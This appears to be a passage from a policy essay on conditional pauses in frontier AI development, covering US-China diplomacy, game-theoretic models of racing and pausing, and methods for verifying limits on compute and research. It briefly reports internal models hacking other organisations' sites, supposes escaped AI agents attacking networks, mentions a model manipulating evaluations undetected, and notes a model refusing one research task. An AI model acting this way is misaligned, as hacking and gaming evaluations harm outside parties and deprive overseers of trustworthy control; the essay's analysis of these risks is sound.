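The best-known conditional offer is in Anthropic's June statement, which Scientific American dates to the 4th. Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, and it promised research and other work towards systems that would let developers verify that others had stopped. If such systems existed, it "expect[ed]" to slow down or pause, provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is a prediction about the company's own conduct, and it depends on systems that do not exist yet.

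Anthropic acknowledged that developers can hide a training run more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, that the equipment has many legitimate uses, and that whoever continues in secret might take the lead. It left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes, all of which the designers of a pause must decide.

Anthropic had promised to pause on its own under certain conditions, but it dropped that commitment in the 2026 revision of its safety policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic argued some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. The response to a 2023 call for a pause gives this argument some support. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, but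 no company paused. According to Lawfare, this was because no company could be confident that the others would follow.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let countries control the speed of automated AI research. They did not commit themselves or their employers to a pause, or say under what conditions they would accept one.

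The nearest thing to a triggered pause came that same month, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that both companies stopped training their new models and largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards, but that neither "instituted any formal pause". The episode suggests that companies will interrupt their work after a serious warning, but that interruptions will be short when each company judges for itself whether it has fixed the problem.

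In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, developers in democratic countries would coordinate their safety standards, and international agreements would come later. White reports that Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, and OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps by Anthropic. One principle, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human help. No formal pause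 had followed by early December.

Critics doubt the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Fudan University in Shanghai made a similar observation about the June statement in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). If everyone stopped at once, the company in front would stay in front. But Anthropic could also lose from a slowdown that let less cautious rivals catch up. The critics' suspicion is a good reason to let someone other than the leading companies decide when a pause begins and ends.

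### The American and Chinese governments in 2026

The Center for American Progress reports that on 8 September, shortly before talks with China on AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Days later, according to White, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused American organisations of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down. Bessent's objection would no longer apply if China agreed to pause, though he may just have picked the most convenient reason to refuse.

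Chinese state television had published two principles that observers widely read as Beijing's terms. The first was that the two sides should distinguish "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The second was that the United States should begin by showing that its rules bound its own companies. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, recommended taking up the first principle by agreeing on a narrow definition of the threats that would require both countries to slow down. It also proposed an emergency line for urgent AI safety concerns.

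After a summit later in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, officials could use the channel to quickly explain that Washington had not ordered the attack. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a back channel to China for such reasons. But neither government has to stop a training run when it receives a warning through the channel.

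Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent claimed a more specific result, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks recorded this. Without a text, officials could later disagree about what their leaders had accepted, and nobody would know what to verify.

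### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Bessent's remark reflects a common belief that a state does better to race, whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines that belief with a model in which two states each choose to race or pause. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which now calls for a prohibition on superintelligence.

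A state that wins safely receives 1, and its rival receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. If the winner loses control of its ASI, both states receive −*C*. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing loses control 15% of the time, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that wins after pausing never loses control.

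Let *L* be the chance that the rival wins if both states make the same choice, and *s* the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85). The advantage in speed from racing is *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* measures uncertainty about what it takes to build ASI. If the rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing too when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1.

If the rival races, the state should still pause only when

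*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^(*B*) − 1) × *L* − 1.

For two equally capable states, *L* is one half, and the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Pausing is better if the rival pauses, when *C* is above | Pausing is better even if the rival races, when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

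In the first row, both states race if they consider a catastrophe less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above 8.9 times, both pause whatever the other does. In between, each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Conditional offers like Anthropic's are most useful in this middle range, where the main obstacle to a pause is the states' lack of confidence in each other. Below this range, a state would break the deal even if it could see that its rival was complying.

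A large lead can remove the middle range. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, with *W* and *σ* as in the first row. For values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause whatever the other state does. The other state should race, because racing alone raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". An agreement would then have to offer the lagging state more than mutual restraint.

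The model favours pausing because it assumes that a state that pauses can still win the race and that its ASI is then perfectly safe. This describes slow and completely successful safety work better than it describes a halt. If a pause still left a 5% risk of losing control, and the speed advantage from racing stayed the same, the lowest *C* at which equal states would both pause in the first case would rise from 1.6 to 2.7. The states also choose only once and cannot pretend to pause, and the model leaves out companies, elections and any third country.

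Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because fear of losing control of AI is growing. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes, but admit that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Most of their evidence comes from Western countries, so it is a poor guide to how China's leaders weigh the danger. White reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September that AI could threaten the Communist Party, which may be more relevant evidence of the leaders' views than an American poll.

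### Whether the trigger would work

A conditional pause is easier to accept than an immediate halt because governments give up nothing until they have evidence. Chatham House suggests that durable rules for AI may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become politically harder than coordinating. Governments that had already agreed on a trigger could then act without starting negotiations from scratch.

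Governments that wait for a warning sign might still act too late. Anthropic reported that the length of task AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. If governments set a trigger at a quarter of the length they considered dangerous, they would have two doublings, or eight months, in which to respond. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, they would have only two months to confirm the sign, settle any dispute and stop training in several countries. They would therefore have to do most of the preparation before the trigger, including building the systems for verifying the pause. Anthropic notes that comparable systems for other technologies took decades to build.

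A warning sign could also make states more tempted to race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, greater certainty about how to build ASI makes states less willing to pause. When *σ* falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in the table, the catastrophe has to look twice as bad before equal states prefer a mutual pause. A breakthrough that convinced leaders of the danger might also convince them that victory was close. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, so governments would do better to bind themselves before the sign appears.

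If a warning sign appeared in an American laboratory while Chinese companies were six months behind, Beijing would probably see a security threat, and Washington might suspect Beijing of trying to gain time. The two governments also lack a shared vocabulary. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has found many different definitions of "loss of control" in China. Numerical triggers would leave less to argue about. So would a rule that a short pause begins automatically while a neutral panel examines the evidence, though a rival could abuse it by raising false alarms.

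Honest testing could also put a company at a disadvantage. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a company must stop developing a model that an institute finds too dangerous, while its competitors may continue developing theirs. A company that tests thoroughly for dangerous capabilities therefore risks falling behind one that tests less carefully, or that tests late and calls the results ambiguous. The version by Alaga and Schuett in which every developer pauses when any model fails would reduce the incentive to test poorly, but the least careful company could then force all the others to pause. Wagman's warning signs include a model's attempt to manipulate an evaluation, but a successful attempt might go undetected.

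Evaluators with the same access as employees would make it harder for a company to hide results. But as Wagman observes, they solve the problem only inside the laboratory, not between rival states. Beijing would still not know whether an American company had continued in secret, and a government that wanted a model for its armed forces might help the company do so.

A conditional pause is less likely to cause a war than a policy of sabotage or a treaty that authorises strikes, because it gives no one permission to attack and rarely interrupts anyone's work. The risk of war rises again if one government believes that another has reached an agreed warning sign and is hiding it. Trade penalties would take months to have any effect, so a frightened government might consider sabotage, as under MAIM. The rival's AI would by then be far more advanced than an early halt would have allowed.

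## What inspectors can verify and what they would miss

A conditional pause, like any other limit on AI, requires governments to find out whether their rivals are complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides that task into four checks. After developers declare what they have done with their chips, inspectors have to confirm that the declared work produced the models in question, that those models meet the agreed rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that nobody has an undeclared data centre. A cheater will exploit whichever check is weakest, so close monitoring of declared sites achieves little if other sites are easy to hide.

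Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which might eventually be enough on its own to check compliance.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Chips keep protected records of what they have run | Some security features are common, but the rest need research and perhaps new chips |
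| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research, though some versions could fit existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate how much work the chips did and check that the declared work adds up to it | Needs research, though the sensors could fit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Could start soon |
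| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Already in use |

The verification layers that governments could use soon all depend on people, who may lie or stay loyal to a secret project. A determined state could probably get around the other three layers until researchers solve several difficult problems.

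### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026, *How to Catch a GPU*) think inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a monitored data centre, because few companies control the supply chain. If that failed, governments could halt production. With these controls, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

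Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But sales records often show who owns a chip but not where it is. Epoch AI had linked only 15% of the chips to specific facilities, although it looked only for large sites.

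Satellites can help inspectors find the largest data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a fairly small building. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The table shows how quickly the visible signs disappear as data centres get smaller. Its last column uses the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assumed for their proposed treaty, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

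| H100-equivalents | Power | What satellites could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers unusual for the size of the building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 4 months |

These limits apply to owners who don't try to hide. If an owner does, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They also warn that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

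How much a hidden site matters depends on the limits that governments choose. A site with 10,000 H100s would need almost four months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, giving informants and spies some time to notice it. The same site could break the treaty's much lower limit in little more than a day. The treaty also limits undeclared clusters to 16 H100s, about 600 times smaller than the clusters that satellites can reliably detect.

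Electricity records have similar limits. A utility would notice a new customer drawing 10 megawatts day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much. A site with 100 H100s uses no more power than a mid-size business, and there are millions of such businesses. Inspectors would also need the utility's records, which a cheating government could withhold or falsify.

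Once inspectors know where chips should be, they can check in several ways that the chips are still there. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examined ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. They rate checks of shipping documents as unintrusive but not very effective, because people can forge them. They rate on-site visits as highly effective but intrusive and expensive, with video inspections in between.

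The most promising new method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. The method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as effective and unintrusive, and suggest running it continuously, then using video inspections or visits when something looks wrong.

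Inspectors can also be deceived during visits. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers in place of equipment that had already left, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm the identity of the people they meet and test that the equipment works. If a few smugglers could deceive inspectors this way, a government could presumably do it better. Inspectors would need to arrive at short notice and compare what they saw with records that the host did not control.

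### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors can most easily verify that a chip is switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the reliable last resort, and think inspectors could still monitor known chips even if the agreement's limits fell. But governments also want ways to let permitted work continue.

Resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras could show whether anyone had added, removed or rewired chips, but not what the chips were computing. Limiting the speed of connections between small groups of chips would help more. Training a large model usually requires many chips to exchange data very quickly, while running a finished model requires much less data exchange, so slow connections could block most large training runs and still allow a chatbot to operate. This would work less well if researchers improved methods of training over slow connections, which is one reason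 the treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts that research.

An operator would declare its work, and inspectors would rerun random parts of it on a small cluster that both sides trust. They would then check whether the declared work explains all the activity that power meters and other sensors recorded. But every measurement has some error. If inspectors could estimate the work of 100,000 H100s to within 2%, unreported work equal to that of 2,000 H100s might go unnoticed, which is enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in six days. Inspectors would also need to recognise code and data designed to mislead the spot checks, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

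Network taps would show more, because they would copy the data that chips exchange. Chip features could show the most, but the Chinese government would have to trust that American-designed chips recorded their work accurately and contained no hidden spying tools. The US government would have the same worry about Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues suggest developing ways to scan a chip and confirm that it matches a published design. Owners might still have to replace chips whose security was too weak.

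Nobody can say with much confidence how long this would take. Location checks could be in use within about a year if Avellar and Grunewald are right. Kokotajlo's estimate of 6 to 18 months for Plan A's monitoring hardware looks optimistic, since his own project gave the core work poor ratings. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear arms control had decades to refine its methods, whereas policymakers have focused intensely on advanced AI only since 2023. A government that signed an agreement soon should therefore expect to rely at first on inspectors, informants and switched-off chips.

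### Checking research

Limits on training become less effective if researchers keep finding ways to train with less computing power. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check compliance with a ban on such research, but leaves open exactly what the ban should cover. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a state with a secret project, a known AI company, and academics or others with few resources.

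A ban would be hard to verify because much AI research needs little equipment. Scher cites a study of the technical innovations behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no way to find all clusters that small.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters, which inspectors can detect more easily. The work also requires rare skills, so there are fewer people to monitor. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter number in the thousands or tens of thousands. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave.

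He compares 28 mechanisms, including five that are not verification in the usual sense, such as telling researchers the rules. The main mechanisms vary widely in how intrusive they are.

Whistleblower programmes are the least intrusive option. The American securities regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, Scher suggests anonymous reporting channels and asylum for informants and their families. Rewards for informants should work best against large projects, because more people know about them. They are least useful against small teams that need only a few chips.

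Inspectors could also interview researchers, just as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may question staff at the sites they visit. An official from the researcher's own country could attend to prevent abuse. Employment and financial records would help inspectors choose whom to question. If several leading researchers left their jobs and none of them published or appeared at another company, inspectors should ask where they had gone. Lie detectors might produce a few leads, but scientists have not shown them to be reliable.

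Embedded auditors would be more intrusive. American regulators have stationed inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and similar teams could work inside AI companies. Companies might also have to register research plans in advance, keep records of meetings and experiments, and have at least five employees from different divisions certify that no forbidden work was under way. The certificates would take little effort but would not stop a competent conspiracy.

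The most intrusive mechanisms would monitor researchers' work computers or make them work in secure rooms without personal devices. Scher warns that governments could use such monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He prefers automated code reviews that would involve a human only after finding a possible violation. These would protect privacy better than a person reading everything, but they would work only if the software recognised forbidden research and nobody could deceive it.

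Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence services are the best way to find secret projects, and that automated reviews are the best way to monitor known organisations. He also wants inspectors to check all training on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might invent a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but using it in a large declared data centre would reveal it. Inspectors would miss the algorithm if the team also had a large hidden data centre, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

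### Finished models that do the research

Inference has become the largest gap in this system. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted lets people keep running existing models. This seemed a fairly small risk in 2025, but models have since become much better at AI research.

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and observed no bottleneck that would prevent more.

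*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a narrower skill, choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Twenty-four human experts took part, at least two for each of eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or defending a model against hostile prompts. An expert or an AI model proposed the experiments, and either way the same coding agent ran them on a single H100, for up to 40 hours of chip time.

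Claude Opus 5.5 attempted seven of the tasks and refused the eighth. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, so a result that took the expert 40 hours of chip time would take the model about 17. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models on this measure has doubled about every three months.

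One H100 is far below the treaty's limit of 16, so inspectors would not look for these experiments. The 40 hours do not include the computing power needed to run the model itself, but the model could legally run on a declared cluster while the user ran the experiments elsewhere. A treaty signed now on the 2025 terms would therefore permit people to use models that can do some of the research it bans.

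These results do not show that AI can already replace a whole research team. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks gave quick and clear feedback, which real research often does not. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computing used, improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although newer models came close to an acceptable standard.

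A separate pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), found that people using Claude Fable 5 to speed up a training program needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Humans still did part of the work.

A shortage of chips may also hold back a secret project. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling of speed at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that research depends on computing power rather than labour. But he still thinks it plausible that a lack of chips for experiments will slow progress later, or that some improvements appear only in very large training runs. If so, a hidden AI researcher would produce many ideas that it could not properly test, and chip controls would still limit secret research even after they no longer limited who could run such a researcher.

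Inspectors could check how people use finished models. Software would examine the requests and answers on every monitored chip and flag forbidden research. AI companies already screen for other misuse, so Scher thinks screening for AI research too would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the software covered every chip would be much harder. People could also disguise their requests. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so even a small unmonitored share could be enough for someone with a copy of a capable model to do the forbidden research.

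Such screening would extend verification from a few thousand researchers to everyone who uses AI. Automatic filters that kept no records of innocent conversations would limit the intrusion, but users would have to trust governments not to expand the list of forbidden subjects.

Alternatively, chips could be designed to run only models on an approved list. Nobody would have to read people's conversations, but nobody can currently prove that a model lacks a particular skill, so a cautious list would exclude many of the most useful models. Companies and their customers would object strongly. Scher also suggests preventing the development and spread of models that can do AI research. Governments would have to act before people had copied these models, and each one that a company releases for download before an agreement makes the agreement harder to verify.

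### Chips in one country and users in another

Location checks do not show who is using a chip. A data centre can keep every chip where its licence requires and rent the computing power to a customer on another continent.

The United States has started to regulate remote access to AI chips, which had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips abroad without importing any. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes a rule that took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

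To enforce such a rule, officials must find out who the customers really are. Avellar and Grunewald, writing before the rule, described audits of how much computing power a cloud provider supplies to each customer, which they rate as moderately effective and fairly intrusive. Stricter identity checks, which they also discuss, can uncover hidden owners before a sale but cannot show what a customer does afterwards. They rate a third method, comparing a customer's stated purpose with its known business, as least effective. A customer that used several providers through different companies might look small to each provider, so auditors would have to combine the providers' records.

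The American rule depends on whether the customer is Chinese, but an international agreement would have to cover any prohibited work, whoever ordered it. An American company renting chips in Malaysia could break a limit on training as easily as a Chinese one. The records that providers keep for the American rule could still be useful later, and Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test methods for a wider agreement. But China may be reluctant to adopt a system that began as a way to restrict its own companies.

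Remote use of chips is a smaller problem under a treaty that covers nearly all countries, because inspectors at the data centre can check the work no matter where the customer is. It matters most under a partial agreement, which members could evade by renting chips in countries that have not joined.

### What an inspection gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because inspections that reassure one government can endanger another. An agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but the same information may help a rival attack or overtake the state that provides it. If one side needs more transparency than the other can safely allow, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would prefer mutual restraint.

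A complete register of AI chips would also serve as a list of targets for sabotage or strikes. The risk is modest for the largest sites, which satellites reveal anyway, but greater for smaller and military sites, whose owners may rely on secrecy for protection. Inspectors would also learn how to disable a building by seeing where its power enters and how its cooling works.

Inspections could also help a rival catch up. Someone who examines a company's training code to confirm that it contains no forbidden methods may learn valuable permitted ones, and the theft of model weights would be even worse.

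METR's investigation of Anthropic shows how sensitive this information is, even when the company invites the investigator in. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it with the stated aim of withholding confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

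Governments could adopt a similar arrangement in which inspectors see everything but report only whether they found a violation. However, readers of METR's report have to trust METR, an independent body from the same country as Anthropic. The Chinese government would hardly accept an American inspector's assurance that secret evidence cleared an American company. It would want its own experts to see the evidence, and they are the people Anthropic and the US government would least want to show it to.

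Technology might reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Baker and colleagues propose analysing confidential data on small clusters that both sides have secured, so that only the result leaves the building. This would protect a company's algorithms much better than human inspection would, but the equipment still needs development. Until it is ready, governments can use checks that reveal little, such as measuring response times, setting up whistleblower channels and confirming that chips are switched off. Physically protecting data centres would also help, because a state that could survive the loss of any one of them would have less to fear from declaring where they all were.

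### What carries over from nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem and sometimes solved it with a narrow measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a case under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. Inspectors could not tell the two missiles apart from the outside, so they measured neutrons from the warheads. The neutron pattern differed between the missiles, which let inspectors identify them without taking a warhead apart.

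Fujimoto and Benz point out that independent experts can repeat a physical measurement and agree on the result, whereas no accepted test shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings, but their methods are not yet mature enough to settle a dispute between governments. Chip counts and power use are the best basis for an agreement because they are physical quantities, though they measure danger only indirectly.

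Other arms control practices are easier to apply to AI. Starting with their first arms limitation agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other remote means each used to monitor the other. A similar promise about data centres would be a small concession and would not require anyone to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear verification, a refusal to cooperate can count against the suspected state, which puts pressure on governments that keep inspectors out.

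Nuclear experience is less helpful on who builds the technology and how fast it changes. Governments built nuclear weapons, and the technology changed over decades, whereas private companies build advanced AI and may change their methods while diplomats are still negotiating how to inspect them. AI inspectors would also need continuous monitoring, because a chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work at any moment. Nuclear inspectors could often rely on periodic visits, since a missile stays the same kind of missile after they leave.

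Countries may not use even a well-designed right of inspection. According to Scher, no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. Such a request amounts to an accusation, which can damage relations even when it is correct and embarrasses the accuser when it is mistaken. An AI agreement could avoid some of this by choosing inspection sites at random.

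## From detection to response: how long an agreement can hold and how it ends

Finding a violation is of little use if the violator has already gained what it wanted. If inspectors discover a secret project ten months after it began, and the other government needs two more months to restart its own programme, the response comes after a year. That is too late if the project needs only nine months to gain the lead. An American assessment prepared in 1989 for the START nuclear arms treaty distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. All three have to be completed before the violator gains the lead.

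Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled this window for a pause in AI development in *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026). In the main example, one country leads another by six months, and both stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research. If the follower secretly resumed, it would need 12 months to catch up. At first, about four-fifths of its progress would come from learning what the leader had already done. As the gap closed, there would be less to learn, and the follower would have to rely on its own slower research.

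### How much monitoring an agreement needs and can afford

Gan treats the agreement as a game in which each government either pauses or advances. Four outcomes matter to a government.

| Payoff | What happens | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | It advances secretly and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| *C* | Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| *R* | Both countries race | 1.0 |
| *S* | It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

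These values follow from assumed stakes. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless only one advances. The probability of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. Without monitoring, each government does better by advancing, whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

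Let *m* be the monthly rate at which monitoring would uncover a breakout, and *w* the length of the response window in months. The chance that a breakout stays hidden for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). If the other country discovers it in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets only *R*. Cheating is therefore worth, on average,

e^(−*mw*) × *T* + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *R*.

To deter cheating, this must be no more than *C*. Rearranging gives e^(−*mw*) ≤ (*C* − *R*)/(*T* − *R*), and taking logarithms gives *m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]. The number *ξ* measures how tempting it is to cheat.

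Monitoring also has to be affordable. If each country pays *η* for every unit of *m*, it will join only if *C* − *ηm* is at least *R*, the value of having no agreement. That means *m* can be at most (*C* − *R*)/*η*. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of monitoring satisfies both conditions:

*ξ*/*w* ≤ *m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*.

In the main example, *ξ* is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires 0.383/12 = 0.0319 findings a month. Gan sets *η* at 27, so the countries will accept at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. The required rate is below this maximum, so the agreement can begin. It remains possible if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

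### Why the window shrinks during a pause

The 12-month window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A violator that starts a year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. The gap between the two countries' AI stays the same, but the follower can close it sooner.

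| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the window is shorter than 6.89 months. Enough monitoring could still deter cheating at month 24, but it would leave each country with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it expects from a race. The governments would then prefer no agreement, even though neither had cheated and the leader was as far ahead as before.

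A fixed inspection standard can therefore become inadequate. An agreement might require inspectors to detect any breakout within a year, which would be just soon enough at the start. If the follower broke out at month 12 and inspectors found the project ten months later, they would have met that requirement, but the follower would already have caught up, 8.61 months after breaking out.

Slow responses also shorten the time an agreement can hold. The main example assumes that the leader can restart immediately. If restarting takes one month, the agreement stops working after month 14.8 instead of month 18.9, and if it takes two months, the agreement stops working after month 10.9. A company that had reassigned its researchers and converted its data centres to other work might easily need that long.

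Cheaper monitoring has the opposite effect. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, after which the scheduled restart would come before a violator could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin.

The two countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In the simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10% risk assumed in the game raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, the countries will pay more to prevent it, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. This still works if checking the research raises the cost of monitoring by as much as 27%.

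### How much the dates can tell us

Governments should not plan around month 18.9, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, and small changes to them change the date a lot. If the leader expected to win 55% of strategic control in a race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the assumed cost.

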